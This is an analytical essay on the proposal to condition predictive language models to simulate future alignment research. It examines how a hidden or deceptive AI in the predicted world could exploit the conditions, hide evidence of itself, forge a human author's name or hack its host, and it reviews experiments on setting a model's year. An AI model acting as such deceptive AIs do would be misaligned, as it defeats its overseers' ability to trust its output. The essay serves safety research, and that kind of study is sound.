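| Chance that each half works | Baseline (m) | Predict the whole plan | Predict each half separately | Carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 49.7% | 82.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 1% | 98.8% | 97.8% | 81% |
| 90% | 40% | 54.9% | 33.0% | 81% |

When a plan is unlikely to work, predicting the worlds where it succeeds gives far better results than carrying it out, because the condition excludes the worlds where it fails. Splitting the condition across two runs helps here, because each run then conditions on a one-in-ten event, which favours a hidden AI much less than a single one-in-a-hundred event does. When the plan would probably work anyway, splitting does slight harm, because the user takes the baseline risk twice. If the model already gives a hidden AI a 40 per cent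 chance, it is better not to use the model at all.

The comparison makes prediction look somewhat better than it is. It assumes that nothing can be done after a plan fails in reality, though people can often try something else, and that a successful plan leaves a written solution the user can apply. But the table also leaves out an advantage of prediction. The post notes that a plan might solve alignment in theory while destroying any chance of putting the solution into practice. Such a plan would be terrible to carry out but very useful to predict, because the user could apply the solution in a world where that chance remains.

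### Feeding one report into the next run

Splitting also works only if the halves can be done separately. If the second half builds on what researchers discover in the first, the user has to put the first predicted report into the next prompt, which is the shortcut that Hubinger and colleagues reject. Jermyn's follow-up post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), calls this importing research from the future. He thought this "almost guarantees that there is a powerful AGI involved". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work.

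Each import adds another report that appears without the work behind it, and the probabilities multiply. Suppose the original condition has a 10 per cent chance, each import has a 1 per cent chance of appearing without a hidden AI, and the baseline is 0.01 per cent.

| Run | Chance of the whole condition without a hidden AI | Human-made |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 99.9% |
| Second, with one import | 0.1% | 90.9% |
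| Third, with two imports | 0.001% | 9.1% |
| Fourth, with three imports | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

A start that looks almost perfectly safe becomes almost certainly unsafe by the fourth run. Hubinger and colleagues note that this compounding is limited, because the model will eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model like itself wrote the imported research. They don't find this reassuring, since the model may not treat that predictor as trustworthy.

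The user can instead read a report, such as the researchers' regrets that Jermyn suggested asking for, and use it to choose a better question without including the report in the next prompt. The report then can't make that prompt less likely, but the researchers in the new prediction have to start without the earlier results. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* leaves open how to combine predictions for work that has to happen in sequence.

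### Many runs at once

Running predictions side by side avoids the imports. The earlier example of 100 independent runs, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one bad output, applies to a user with a baseline of 0.01 per cent who imposes a one-in-a-hundred condition on each run. To keep the total risk near 1 per cent, the risk per run could be only 0.01 per cent, which the baseline already reaches without any condition.

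If the risks are fully correlated, the total risk stays at 1 per cent, but partial correlation is more realistic. Suppose half of each run's 1 per cent risk comes from a definite answer that all the runs share, and half from chance within each run. Then the probability of at least one bad output in a hundred runs is about 40 per cent.

The user can't rely on the correlation, because a hidden AI would have a reason to reduce it. A model that knows the world only through the internet has to judge from online evidence whether such an AI exists. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out that the AI could hide that evidence, leaving the model unsure. The average chance of a hidden AI would stay the same, but the model's answer would vary from run to run, so a user who took many samples would be more likely to get at least one bad one.

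Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing the answers from similar runs and taking the majority answer, so that an occasional bad output is outvoted. This fails if the bad output does harm before the vote, and they give the example of a model that predicts an AI trying to hack the computers it runs on. Majority voting also helps less with a long report than with a yes-or-no question, since a hundred research reports will rarely share a sentence to vote on.

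### Could a hidden AI meet any condition?

All of these calculations set s to 1. Rereading *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* after its publication, Jermyn noticed how much the results depended on this assumption. If the hidden AI has to guess what the user will ask for, s is only the chance that it guesses correctly. He proposed writing ten different useful conditions and picking one at random. Even an AI that knew the whole list would have at most a one in ten chance of guessing correctly. With m and c at 1 per cent, lowering s from 1 to 0.1 raises the chance of a human-made world from about 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

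This objection has a logical basis. A hidden AI produces only one history, so its chances of producing mutually exclusive conditions can't add up to more than 1. It therefore can't be nearly certain to produce each of two such conditions, and for a thousand of them the average s can be no more than 0.1 per cent. In Jermyn's example, perhaps any of 1,000 weather patterns would push the politics of the predicted world in a useful direction, and the user could choose one by lottery.

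James Lucassen, who wrote the post with Hubinger, replied that the lottery gains less than it seems to. He imagined four mutually exclusive helpful events, each with a one in four chance of happening anyway. If the user picks one at random as the condition, a hidden AI gains no advantage, because it also has a one in four chance of matching the choice. But one of the four was bound to happen, so the user would have had the same benefit without a condition.

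He then reduced the chance of each event to one in eight, so that half the time none of them happens. The hidden AI still matches the random choice one time in four, twice as often as chance, so the odds of a hidden AI double. They would also double if the user asked for a world where any one of the four events happens, which has a probability of one half.

This result holds for any number of equally likely, mutually exclusive events. If there are k events, each with probability c, the hidden AI's chance of matching a random choice is at best 1/k. The odds of a hidden AI then multiply by 1/(kc), where kc is the probability that one of the events happens. Jermyn accepted the point and took it as a reason to use the least specific condition that works. Lucassen agreed but wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning the idea, in case it still helped in more complicated situations.

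The lottery may still be useful, because a broad condition is hard to write down. A news story about a chip shortage has to give a specific cause. If the user draws that cause at random from a list of plausible ones, the invented story needn't make a hidden AI seem any more likely than the phrase "a chip shortage for some reason" would.

The objection also removes an absurd consequence of setting s to 1 for everything in a prompt, which is that every long prompt would be overwhelming evidence of a hidden AI. The exact wording of fifty invented news articles has a tiny probability in any world, and a hidden AI would have to foresee each reporter's name and each turn of phrase to be certain of producing it. If the user picks a reporter's name at random from 1,000 equally common ones, both c and s fall by a factor of 1,000, and their ratio stays the same.

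The dangerous parts of a prompt are those an AI could foresee and would have a reason to bring about. An outstanding report on AI safety is an obvious example, because any user of this method would want one and researchers have published the plan. Drawing names at random doesn't make the request for such a report any harder to predict.

The value of s also depends on motive. Hubinger and colleagues expect that many malign AIs wouldn't care about fooling the people who query a predictor. That would lower s, which is an average over all the hidden AIs to which the model assigns some probability. If one in ten would try to fool these people, and those that tried produced this kind of condition one time in ten, s would be at least 1 per cent. If nothing else added to s, a condition with a c of 1 per cent would then be no evidence either way. But an AI might also produce misleading safety research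 to deceive the people in its own world, which would raise s. Nobody has a good way to estimate these figures, so setting s to 1 is a sensible precaution for the main request, though it greatly overstates the risk from incidental details.

### Strange people or a staged history

The reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* who suspected a hidden AI behind Jermyn's strange worlds made the same comparison. Jermyn and the reader were considering a world that forbids its researchers to run their own simulations. Jermyn guessed that such a world would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, which would look odd but wouldn't stop people from solving alignment. The reader instead expected an AI that was sending the world through "a bunch of weird dances".

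The reader assumed at first that the present world is safe. If a future is very unlikely to follow from a safe present, a larger share of its probability comes from other possible presents, some of which already contain a hostile AI. The reader wasn't sure that presents with a hostile AI would always dominate, but wouldn't have been surprised if they almost always did. The reader wanted to predict only worlds that are reasonably likely given the present.

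The reader also invoked the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical rule for assigning a probability to any string of symbols. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that the rule covers every program that outputs the string when run without input, and gives more weight to programs with shorter descriptions. Jermyn answered that a language model has no obvious reason to prefer short descriptions. This left open his question of why a scheming AI should be more likely than people who happened to do something odd.

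The formula gives a partial answer without the Solomonoff prior. Suppose the religion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising among people left to themselves. With a baseline of 1 per cent, the two explanations are equally likely if a hidden AI would stage such a world about one time in 1,000. A rate that low is easy to believe, so the reader's worry is reasonable. With a baseline of 0.01 per cent, the AI would have to stage it about one time in ten, which is harder to believe because the world is so specific. Jermyn's question is therefore stronger when the model's data come from a time when hidden AIs were implausible.

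### The model's probabilities, not the user's

The m and c in the formula are the model's own beliefs, and the user may misjudge them badly. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that understands international politics well enough to conclude that a major nuclear war is extremely unlikely. Suppose the user thinks the war has a 5 per cent chance and the model gives it 0.01 per cent, with a baseline of 0.01 per cent. The user expects a human-made world with 99.8 per cent confidence, but the model's estimate gives only 50 per cent. A more accurate understanding of politics could therefore make the request more dangerous.

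Hubinger and colleagues think the user should be able to avoid this mistake for future events by eliciting the model's probabilities before imposing the condition. They expect this to be much harder for a counterfactual present, where the user needs to find out what probability the model would have assigned to something that didn't happen according to its data.

The baseline is even harder to judge. The user assumes that the real world contains no hidden AI, but the model doesn't. If the user is right, a very well-informed model might have inferred this and have a low baseline. A less informed model would have to allow for secret projects, and even a well-informed one could not easily rule out an AI that was good at keeping evidence of itself off the internet.

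More recent training data probably raise the baseline probability that the model assigns to a hidden AI. GPT-3.5 learned mostly from text written when AI systems struggled to produce a good essay. By 2026, Wang and colleagues could use one AI to grade the open-ended answers of six others in the experiment described earlier on imagined changes to the world. A model trained on text like theirs has direct evidence that capable AIs exist. That doesn't show that a more powerful AI is secretly shaping events, but it makes the possibility more plausible. Recent training data may also include the posts that describe this proposal, from which the model could learn what users are likely to request and how an AI might exploit those requests.

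Hubinger and colleagues give no estimate of the baseline. The user would have to get one from the model, and *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* leaves open whether there is a safe way to do that. If the model already assigns a high probability to a hidden AI, its answer to a question about hidden AIs might be a prediction of what such an AI would write.

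## Telling the model the date: prompts, metadata and fine-tuning

To get a report set during a chip shortage in 2028, the user first has to get the model to predict text from 2028. Language models usually learn from a mix of documents from all periods. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this makes a document's date a hidden variable, which the model has to estimate from clues in the text. A date in the prompt is one more clue, and the model can give it less weight if other clues suggest a different date.

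The table shows six ways to give the model a date, ordered roughly by how deeply they affect the model. Any user can write a prompt, but tags and time ordering require control over pretraining, and fine-tuning requires a way to train the model further. The question in the fine-tuning example is about 2019 because nobody has real text from 2028 to train on.

| Method | Example for the running request |
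|---|---|
| Plain instruction | "The current year is 2028. Write a report by human researchers on how to detect an AI system that hides its abilities." |
| Date line with period framing | A title page with the date March 2028, the name of a research institute, and a note that the chip shortage delayed the experiments |
| Manufactured period documents | Ten news stories about the shortage from 2026 to 2028, a conference programme and a funding announcement, followed by the title page |
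| Date and web-address tags | A tag with the Alignment Forum's address and a date in March 2028, in the same format as the tags on all the training text |
| Training in time order | The same title page, given to a model that met its training text from oldest to newest |
| Fine-tuning on period text | The title page of a 2019 report, given to a model after further training on a few hundred safety papers from 2016 to 2019 |

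Telling a model the date can affect the words it uses, the year it treats as the present, and the world it describes. A report could use the vocabulary of 2019 but treat 2024 as the past, or get its tenses right but cite a chatbot that didn't exist until 2022. Errors in vocabulary do little harm, but errors about the world are more serious because the world described could contain an AI author.

### What a plain instruction changes

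*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures how models represent the current year in two ways. The first uses verb tense. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". The model's "tense year" is the first year for which present and future verbs together are more probable than past verbs. The second uses ten prompts that ask for the year more directly, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averages the answers to get the model's "stated year".

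The tense year comes from pretraining. Across 13 base models, it differed from the end of the training data by only 10 months on average. In OLMo 2, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, it became later when pretraining switched to a second collection of text whose pattern of years and verbs implied a later date.

The year a model states comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Before this training, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers removed all examples containing a number of 1000 or more, the fine-tuned model consistently gave 2021. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answers consistent, and the dates in the examples helped determine which year the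 model gave.

The two measures also depend on different processes inside the network. In a larger OLMo 2 model, the researchers found that a single direction in the activations at the year's last token carried the tense information. When they replaced the component along this direction with the one from a prompt about another year, the verb's tense changed to match. They found no common mechanism for the stated year; the tokens and layers that mattered most varied with the wording of the question.

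They then tried to change the year with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. It read "The current year is", followed by one of 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A one-billion-parameter model whose fine-tuning had included a line of this kind stated the right year for 94.6 per cent of the targets, but its tense year matched only 1.7 per cent. Without that preparation, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 per cent. The tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave. If a user tells this model that the year is 1988, it will say that it is 1988 but still write about 2005 in the past tense.

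Larger and newer models did better, but not reliably. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, stated the right year every time, and its tense year matched 53.3 per cent of the targets. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also stated the right year every time, but its tense year matched only 1.1 per cent. Only exact matches counted, so a tense year that was off by one was a failure. The prompts were also very short, and a page of dated text might shift the tense year more than one sentence does.

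### Changing the year inside the model

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried two stronger methods on the one-billion-parameter model. In the first, they shifted the dates in the fine-tuning examples by changing every four-digit number by a fixed number of years. They made eight models this way, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The stated year was within one year of the intended year for all eight models, but the tense year matched it exactly for only one.

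The other method, weight editing, directly changes a small part of the network to replace a stored association. One edit targeted the model's completion of "The current year is", and another targeted the links between years and verb tenses. The table gives the tense year each method produced.

| Target year | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted dates | Editing the year–tense links |
|---|---|---|---|
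| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

Editing the links worked well for the tense year but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated fact gave the right stated year in all eight cases but left the tense year between 2020 and 2023. No single method changed both years, and the researchers report no run that combined the two edits.

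Fine-tuning on shifted dates moved the model's tense year forward as far as 2050 but never back before 2020. This is probably because pretraining text contains a huge number of past-tense sentences about years such as 2008 and very few sentences of any kind about 2041, so fine-tuning has less to override when it moves the year forward. If larger models behave the same way, that favours asking about the near future instead of a counterfactual past. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and the attempt to move its tense year to 2223 failed completely.

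Even a correct tense year is weak evidence of how the model pictures the world. The researchers gave OLMo 2 models openings that named an event instead of a year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models favoured the past tense, even though their training data ended in 2023 and these games took place in 2026. The researchers also asked for the latest holders of 18 titles and offices, such as the most recent host of the World Cup. The base models named the holder as of 2023 for only 4 per cent of prompts, and an earlier holder for 81 per cent. The tense year therefore seems to depend more on the numeral in the prompt than on any knowledge of what has happened by then.

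The tense year could still help catch a failure in the running request. If a report dated March 2028 refers to 2027 as the future, the model is probably predicting a document that somebody wrote earlier and dated 2028, such as a forecast or fiction. But correct tense would not show that the report came from a world without powerful AI.

### Date lines and period documents

A date line with some framing gives the model more information than a bare year. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), using books published between 1905 and 1914. Wilkens later summarised these prompting and fine-tuning experiments. The researchers gave GPT-4o a passage, told it the year of publication, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, which they had trained to estimate when prose was written, most often dated the continuations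 to the twenty-first century.

Showing GPT-4o twenty period passages instead of one didn't help. It scored 0.310 with one passage and 0.350 with twenty, on a scale where 0 means that the estimated dates of the continuations have the same distribution as those of the real books. When the researchers instead asked models to answer questions as writers of 1914, up to 20 per cent of the answers contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no writer in 1914 would have used because it describes 1914 from the present.

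Newer models are much better at period style. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of the context, which may be as brief as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897" or may include the author's profession and politics. A model trained to estimate when a text was written dated GPT-4o's answers an average of 79 years too late. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the average error was 4 years.

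The framing affected the content of GPT-5.4's answers as well as their style. When the researchers gave the model the same questions with contexts taken from other questions, its score for writing passages that fit the intended context fell from 68.0 to 54.3 out of 100. Its score on knowledge and reasoning fell from 93.1 to 85.9.

However, no model was fully convincing. The best score for writing passages was 71.7, on a scale set so that genuine period texts average 90. The models tended to caricature the past, filling Victorian dialogue with "thee" and "thou" and making female characters too pious. A model with the same habit might write a 2028 report that mentions the chip shortage on every page. This suggests that manufactured documents should mostly take the shortage for granted, as real ones would. For example, a conference programme with fewer experimental papers than usual may be better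 evidence than another headline about chips.

Style is also a weak test for the request used as the running example, because the English of 2028 will hardly differ from that of 2026. Even on genuine passages from 1831 to 1930, the dating model in *Chronologic* had a typical error of 16.7 years, so it would be little help in telling a report written in 2019 from one written in 2026.

A model can play someone from the past without changing how it represents the facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. When a prompt described the character, the model took on that identity in every test. But neither this prompt nor up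 to 32 questions and answers about the character's life did much to change which statements the model represented as true.

This is less damaging to the proposal than it sounds. A predictor has to represent what the author believes, but it can do so without losing track of the facts, just as a historian can write a good speech for Darwin without forgetting about DNA. The prompts did have a selective effect of this kind, lowering the probe's scores for false statements in general, but by less for those the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether". The proposal needs the model to use the author's world when working out what the author would write, and the probe doesn't directly measure that. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may be tracking something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in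 text.

### Tags on every document

Developers who control pretraining can give dates a more dependable meaning. Hubinger and colleagues propose attaching a tag to every training document that gives its date and web address, with special markers at the start and end of the tag. The model learns that these tags describe when and where text really appeared. To request a report from 2028, the user supplies a tag with a date in that year and the address of a site that publishes serious research.

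The paper suggests putting the tags at random points in the text, so that a user can insert the opening marker anywhere and let the model fill in the rest. If the user does this halfway through the report and the model fills in a date in 2026, the model isn't predicting a report from 2028. If the tags appeared only at the top of documents, the model would be trained to guess the date and source only before seeing any of the text.

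The date and the address also appear in random order, so the user can give the date and have the model predict which sites are likely sources, or give the address and have it predict when the report was published.

The third feature is that all tags in training should be as accurate as the developers can make them, and the model should have good evidence of this. Suppose that, before reading the text, a model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance to a training document really coming from 2028, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance to an older document carrying a 2028 date by mistake. A tag with that date is then about 91 per cent likely to be genuine. If the developers had deliberately put false 2028 tags on one document in 10,000, the probability would fall to about 9 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

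After training, the user can still write a false tag in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues think this is acceptable because the model should have learned only how its training data were collected, and those data contained no false tags. If the model still assigns some probability to mislabelling, they suggest adding more observations that support the date and source.

Researchers had already trained models with dates for other reasons. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple method from 2022, in which Dhingra and colleagues gave a model timestamps while it learned to fill in missing words. They didn't test whether a model would use a future date to predict a future world.

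*TiMoE* (2025) divides the training text into periods and trains a separate model, called an expert, on each one. To process a document, the system combines the predictions of the experts for periods up to the document's date, with equal weight in the simplest version. A date of 2019 would therefore exclude the experts for later periods from contributing to the report, instead of being a clue that the model could discount. This would suit a request about the past, but it would add nothing for 2028, because no expert has been trained on text from that year.

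### Training in time order

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training a model on text in the order in which people wrote it. At every point in training, the model would have to predict text newer than anything it had seen. Asking it for next year's research would then resemble its training task. This addresses their concern that a model trained on shuffled text might keep writing as if it were the present even when the prompt gives a future date.

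The difficulty is teaching the model to predict far ahead. If developers divide twenty years of text into yearly blocks, the model moves into a new year only 19 times. With daily blocks, it moves forward about 7,300 times, but only by a day each time. Hubinger and colleagues think developers may be able to overcome this by starting with a model that reliably predicts the next minute and working towards longer periods. But they think the problem makes the model less likely to learn long-range prediction automatically.

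They report no experiment on time-ordered training. The OLMo 2 results provide a little indirect support, since the tense year moved forward when training switched to a second collection of text that implied a later date. The two collections also differed in size and quality, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order. Time ordering would also be less useful for a counterfactual past, because the model would finish its training on the most recent text.

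### Fine-tuning on period text

In their 2025 experiments, Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from 1905 to 1914. The fine-tuned model's output scored 0.002 on the scale where prompting had scored 0.310 or worse, so the dating model could barely distinguish it from the real books.

Human experts were harder to fool. The researchers chose subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which many then blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 question-and-answer pairs, at a cost of $29.50. The experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a real period source. They chose the real text 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent. They chose the prompted models less often, GPT-4o 10 per cent of the time and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini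 4 per cent.

The later *Chronologic* tests show that this improvement can come with worse performance on other tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period text reduced its average dating error from 27.5 years to 2.9 and raised its score for writing passages from 44.0 to 53.8. But its score for filling in missing phrases and sentences, which often requires following an argument, fell from 65.6 to 38.9, and its score on knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.9 to 62.7. Losses like these would matter a great deal for the running request, which needs good research as well as the right period feel.

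Underwood and colleagues also measured the probabilities models assign to real period answers and to wrong or anachronistic alternatives. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, ranked the real answer above the alternatives in 8.6 per cent of fill-in questions before fine-tuning and 36.2 per cent afterwards. This shift in the model's predictions towards what people of the period actually wrote is closer to what the proposal needs than a convincing imitation. The gain on passages that had to fit a particular context was smaller, from 9.5 to 14.9 per cent, and accuracy on knowledge and reasoning fell slightly.

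The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model is trained to do. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each historical character. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this moved the scores of false beliefs from the character's era by only 0.05. The model defended these beliefs 14.2 per cent of the time when told that many experts disagreed. A more intensive method trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, and then to describe itself as the character. This moved the scores by 0.124, and the model defended the beliefs 62.3 per cent of the time. It also reasoned from them in 70.1 per cent of follow-up questions, compared with 34.5 per cent after the simpler training.

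Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change the era a model writes from. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a nineteenth-century persona that extended well beyond the subject of birds. The predictor view offers a natural explanation. If many documents all use old names for birds, their writers most likely lived when those names were current, and such writers would also write differently about other subjects.

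This is encouraging for the proposal, because it suggests the user may not need period text on every subject. But a model with a nineteenth-century persona isn't necessarily predicting a nineteenth-century world. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues trained on shifted dates also stated the intended year, but their tense years stayed at 2020 for every target in the past.

The bird names also show that fine-tuning can impose conditions the user didn't choose. Ye and colleagues searched for other datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated area, and produced 6,575 of them for eight target behaviours. Machine-learning researchers examined a sample of 64 and tried to pick out a behaviour that each would cause. They were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and an advanced language model was right in 86 per cent. The search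 favoured datasets with surprising effects, so these figures probably exaggerate how unpredictable ordinary training text is.

A model fine-tuned on safety papers from 2016 to 2019 could learn other features the papers share, either along with the year or instead of it. For example, most of their authors had never used a capable chatbot, and many expected powerful AI to come from systems that learn by playing games. Before requesting the report, the user could ask the original and fine-tuned models about unrelated subjects and compare their answers. The user could also have another model read the papers and predict what else training on them might change.

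## Checking whether the model believes the condition

A model given a title page dated March 2028 and ten invented news stories about a chip shortage may correctly infer that a present-day user wrote them as a prompt. If its training data end in 2026, this explanation is more plausible than the pages coming from the future. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model may reach this conclusion if the condition is unlikely enough, partly because its training data probably include other people's prompts and the resulting outputs.

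They consider this a minor problem with the proposal because it's more likely to make the output useless than dangerous. However, a user who doesn't notice the mistake could rely on a report unrelated to the world they described.

### What the model might write instead

The continuation depends on what the model takes the pages to be.

| What the model takes the pages to be | What it would write next |
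|---|---|
| A prompt that the user hasn't finished | Another invented news story, or more instructions for the report |
| An entry in a collection of prompts | The next prompt in the collection, or a sample answer from some other model |
| A role-play or a piece of fiction | A report as somebody in 2026 would imagine it |
| Its own earlier output | Anything |
| Real documents from 2028 | The report that researchers in that world would write |

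The user would quickly notice an extra news story or a list of unrelated prompts. A role-play is harder to spot because it looks like the report the user wanted. But its imagined author knows only what was known in 2026, so the report would lack the two years of research the user was asking for.

Even a perfect predictor can treat the user's pages as part of a collection of prompts, because such collections exist on the internet and might well include those pages. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that a prompt collection wouldn't explain, or removing prompts from the training data. Fine-tuning the model on period text doesn't avoid the problem, because the user still has to ask a question, and the model could extend the question instead of answering it.

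### Text that the model wrote itself

By the tenth page of a long report, a model is mostly continuing text it wrote itself. If it identifies the text as its own, the most likely next words are whatever it is about to write.

Normally, accuracy limits a predictor's output. If 70 per cent of reports like this one would recommend a certain training method, an accurate predictor recommends it 70 per cent of the time. But if the model's own output determines what the report recommends, the method appears as often as the model predicts. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 70 per cent are then both perfectly accurate, so accuracy no longer favours the recommendation that human researchers would make. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it would be very hard to guarantee anything about the output of such a model.

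Even without recognising a particular passage, the model may consider itself a likely source of text like this, just as it might consider any other AI a likely source of an outstanding report.

The problem arises if the model is better at recognising unrealistic text than at writing realistic text. If it imitated human documents perfectly, its output would contain nothing unrealistic to recognise. Hubinger and colleagues expect recognition to be easier in general, but note that writing may be easier for some kinds of problem.

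### Features that are easier to check than to forge

Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding the primes is so difficult that the number became a standard challenge in cryptography, but anyone who has them can check them with a single multiplication. The user couldn't forge a news story from 2028 that printed the newly found factors, because a model capable of long multiplication would notice that the numbers were wrong.

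The user can leave out anything that is impossible to fake and let the model fill the gap with its own uncertainty. However, Hubinger and colleagues point out that the gap may be a clue, because a forger would have to omit exactly that information. The strength of this clue depends on how often real documents contain such information. If one real news story in a hundred does, a set of 50 real stories would have none about 61 per cent of the time, so its absence is weak evidence. If one in twenty does, 50 real stories would have none only 8 per cent of the time, and its absence would multiply the odds that the stories are a prompt rather than real documents by about 13.

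A feature can reveal that a document is fake only if the model can check it. In this respect, a near future is easier to fake than a counterfactual past. A real newspaper from 2028 would contain football scores that the user can't know, but the user can invent them because the model doesn't know them either. An invented front page from 2019 is harder to get right because the model may have learned the real scores.

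Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any method of hiding the prompt will work, because the user would have to be confident that they had removed every feature the model could check. This is a good argument about very capable models, but it is weaker for current ones, which may overlook clues they have the knowledge to notice.

### Predicting a world without being fooled

The alternative is a model that knows it is reading a prompt and predicts what would follow if the prompt were real. An economist can similarly say what would happen if the price of oil doubled without believing that it has. Hubinger and colleagues want the model to treat the user's pages this way, by predicting what its camera would most likely show next if those pages had appeared in the world.

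Ordinary training may not distinguish this model from one that simply predicts longer prompts, because both make the same predictions about genuine documents and differ only when a user supplies a fake one. The result therefore depends on which of the two a neural network learns more easily, and Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain about that.

They think much depends on how the model represents its camera. A model might have learned to predict a specific physical process, such as whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. A prompt typed into a private window is not part of that process, so the model would naturally predict what the websites would show if the prompt had appeared there. Another model might consider every stream of data in the world that matches what it has seen, including the prompts that users type. That model has a good reason to predict another prompt.

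Unfortunately, Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the second kind of camera is the simplest for a predictor to learn. They recommend collecting training data as simply as possible, so that a physical camera takes less information to represent. They recommend this mainly to make a deceptive agent less likely to develop in place of a predictor, but it should help here too. Accurate metadata tags may also help, provided the model assumes its camera covers only training data.

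A model with little understanding of its own situation might be less likely to notice that it is reading a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining gives a model only a weak incentive to learn how it fits into the world. Jacob Pfau, commenting on their post, objected that the incentive should grow as developers clean their data more strictly. Hubinger replied that such knowledge does help in pretraining, for instance in predicting how people selected the data, but much less than it helps a model that acts directly in the world. A very capable predictor is therefore still likely to learn it eventually.

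Hubinger and colleagues also expect companies to solve the problem for commercial reasons, since few people want a model that only writes longer prompts. But companies can make a model useful by training it to be an assistant that answers requests, which is not the kind of predictor the proposal needs.

A model can predict a counterfactual world without believing in it, but to predict the real past well, it may have to know that it isn't in the past. Suppose the user gives the model the first page of a real report from 2019, and the training data include a 2021 review that quotes the report's conclusions. The model can use the review if it knows it is reading the page years later, but would have to guess the conclusions if it took itself to be in 2019. A report from an imagined 2028 has no such review, so the model only has to predict what its authors would write. So a model that gives today's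 date as 2026 hasn't failed, as long as its continuation belongs to the world the user described.

### Asking who wrote the text, and when

The simplest test is to have the model predict the document's author and date. The user can add "This document was written by" after the title page and compare the probabilities of several endings, such as a researcher's name, "a language model" and "a novelist". To test the date, the user can compare the probabilities of different years. If developers trained the model with metadata tags, the user can have it fill in a tag instead.

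The user should look at the probability the model gives each possible answer, especially with a base model, because a single answer doesn't show how uncertain the model is. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked a base model with one billion parameters for the current year, its top answer had an average probability of only 6.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised this to 60 per cent.

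Comparing the probabilities across several conditions is more informative than reading them under just one. In this invented example, the user asks about the same title page in three settings.

| Condition | A human researcher in 2028 | Somebody writing a prompt or fiction | An AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title page alone | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Title page and ten news stories | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| The same, but the title claims a complete solution | 5% | 60% | 35% |

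The news stories make a human researcher about seven times more likely relative to somebody writing a prompt. The new title then makes an AI 28 times more likely relative to a human researcher. The user should keep the stories and go back to the modest title, even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

A model's answers about whether it believes the condition are probably unreliable, because they depend heavily on the question. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed models records of conversations and asked in 20 different ways whether each was a test or real use. On two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 identified at most 5 per cent of the conversations as tests when asked about their motive, but more than 89 per cent of the same conversations when asked about their origin. One explanation is that a realistic task can have a practical purpose and still come from a test.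 A user of the proposal should likewise ask separately whether a page is a prompt, whether it is fiction and when it was written.

A question that mentions tests may also make the model more likely to answer "test". Li and colleagues chose a measure that depends only on how the conversations rank, so it stays the same if the question raises all their scores by a similar amount. The method fails if the question affects some conversations more than others. It also assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues didn't check.

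Authorship questions detect prompts better than they detect hidden AIs. The line after "written by" is part of the predicted document, and a deceptive AI would put a human name there. The user could instead add a later news story that begins "Investigators have now established that the report's author was", but a successful AI could control that story too. The user has good reason to reject the condition if the model gives a high probability to an AI author, but can't conclude from a low probability that the predicted world is free of AI.

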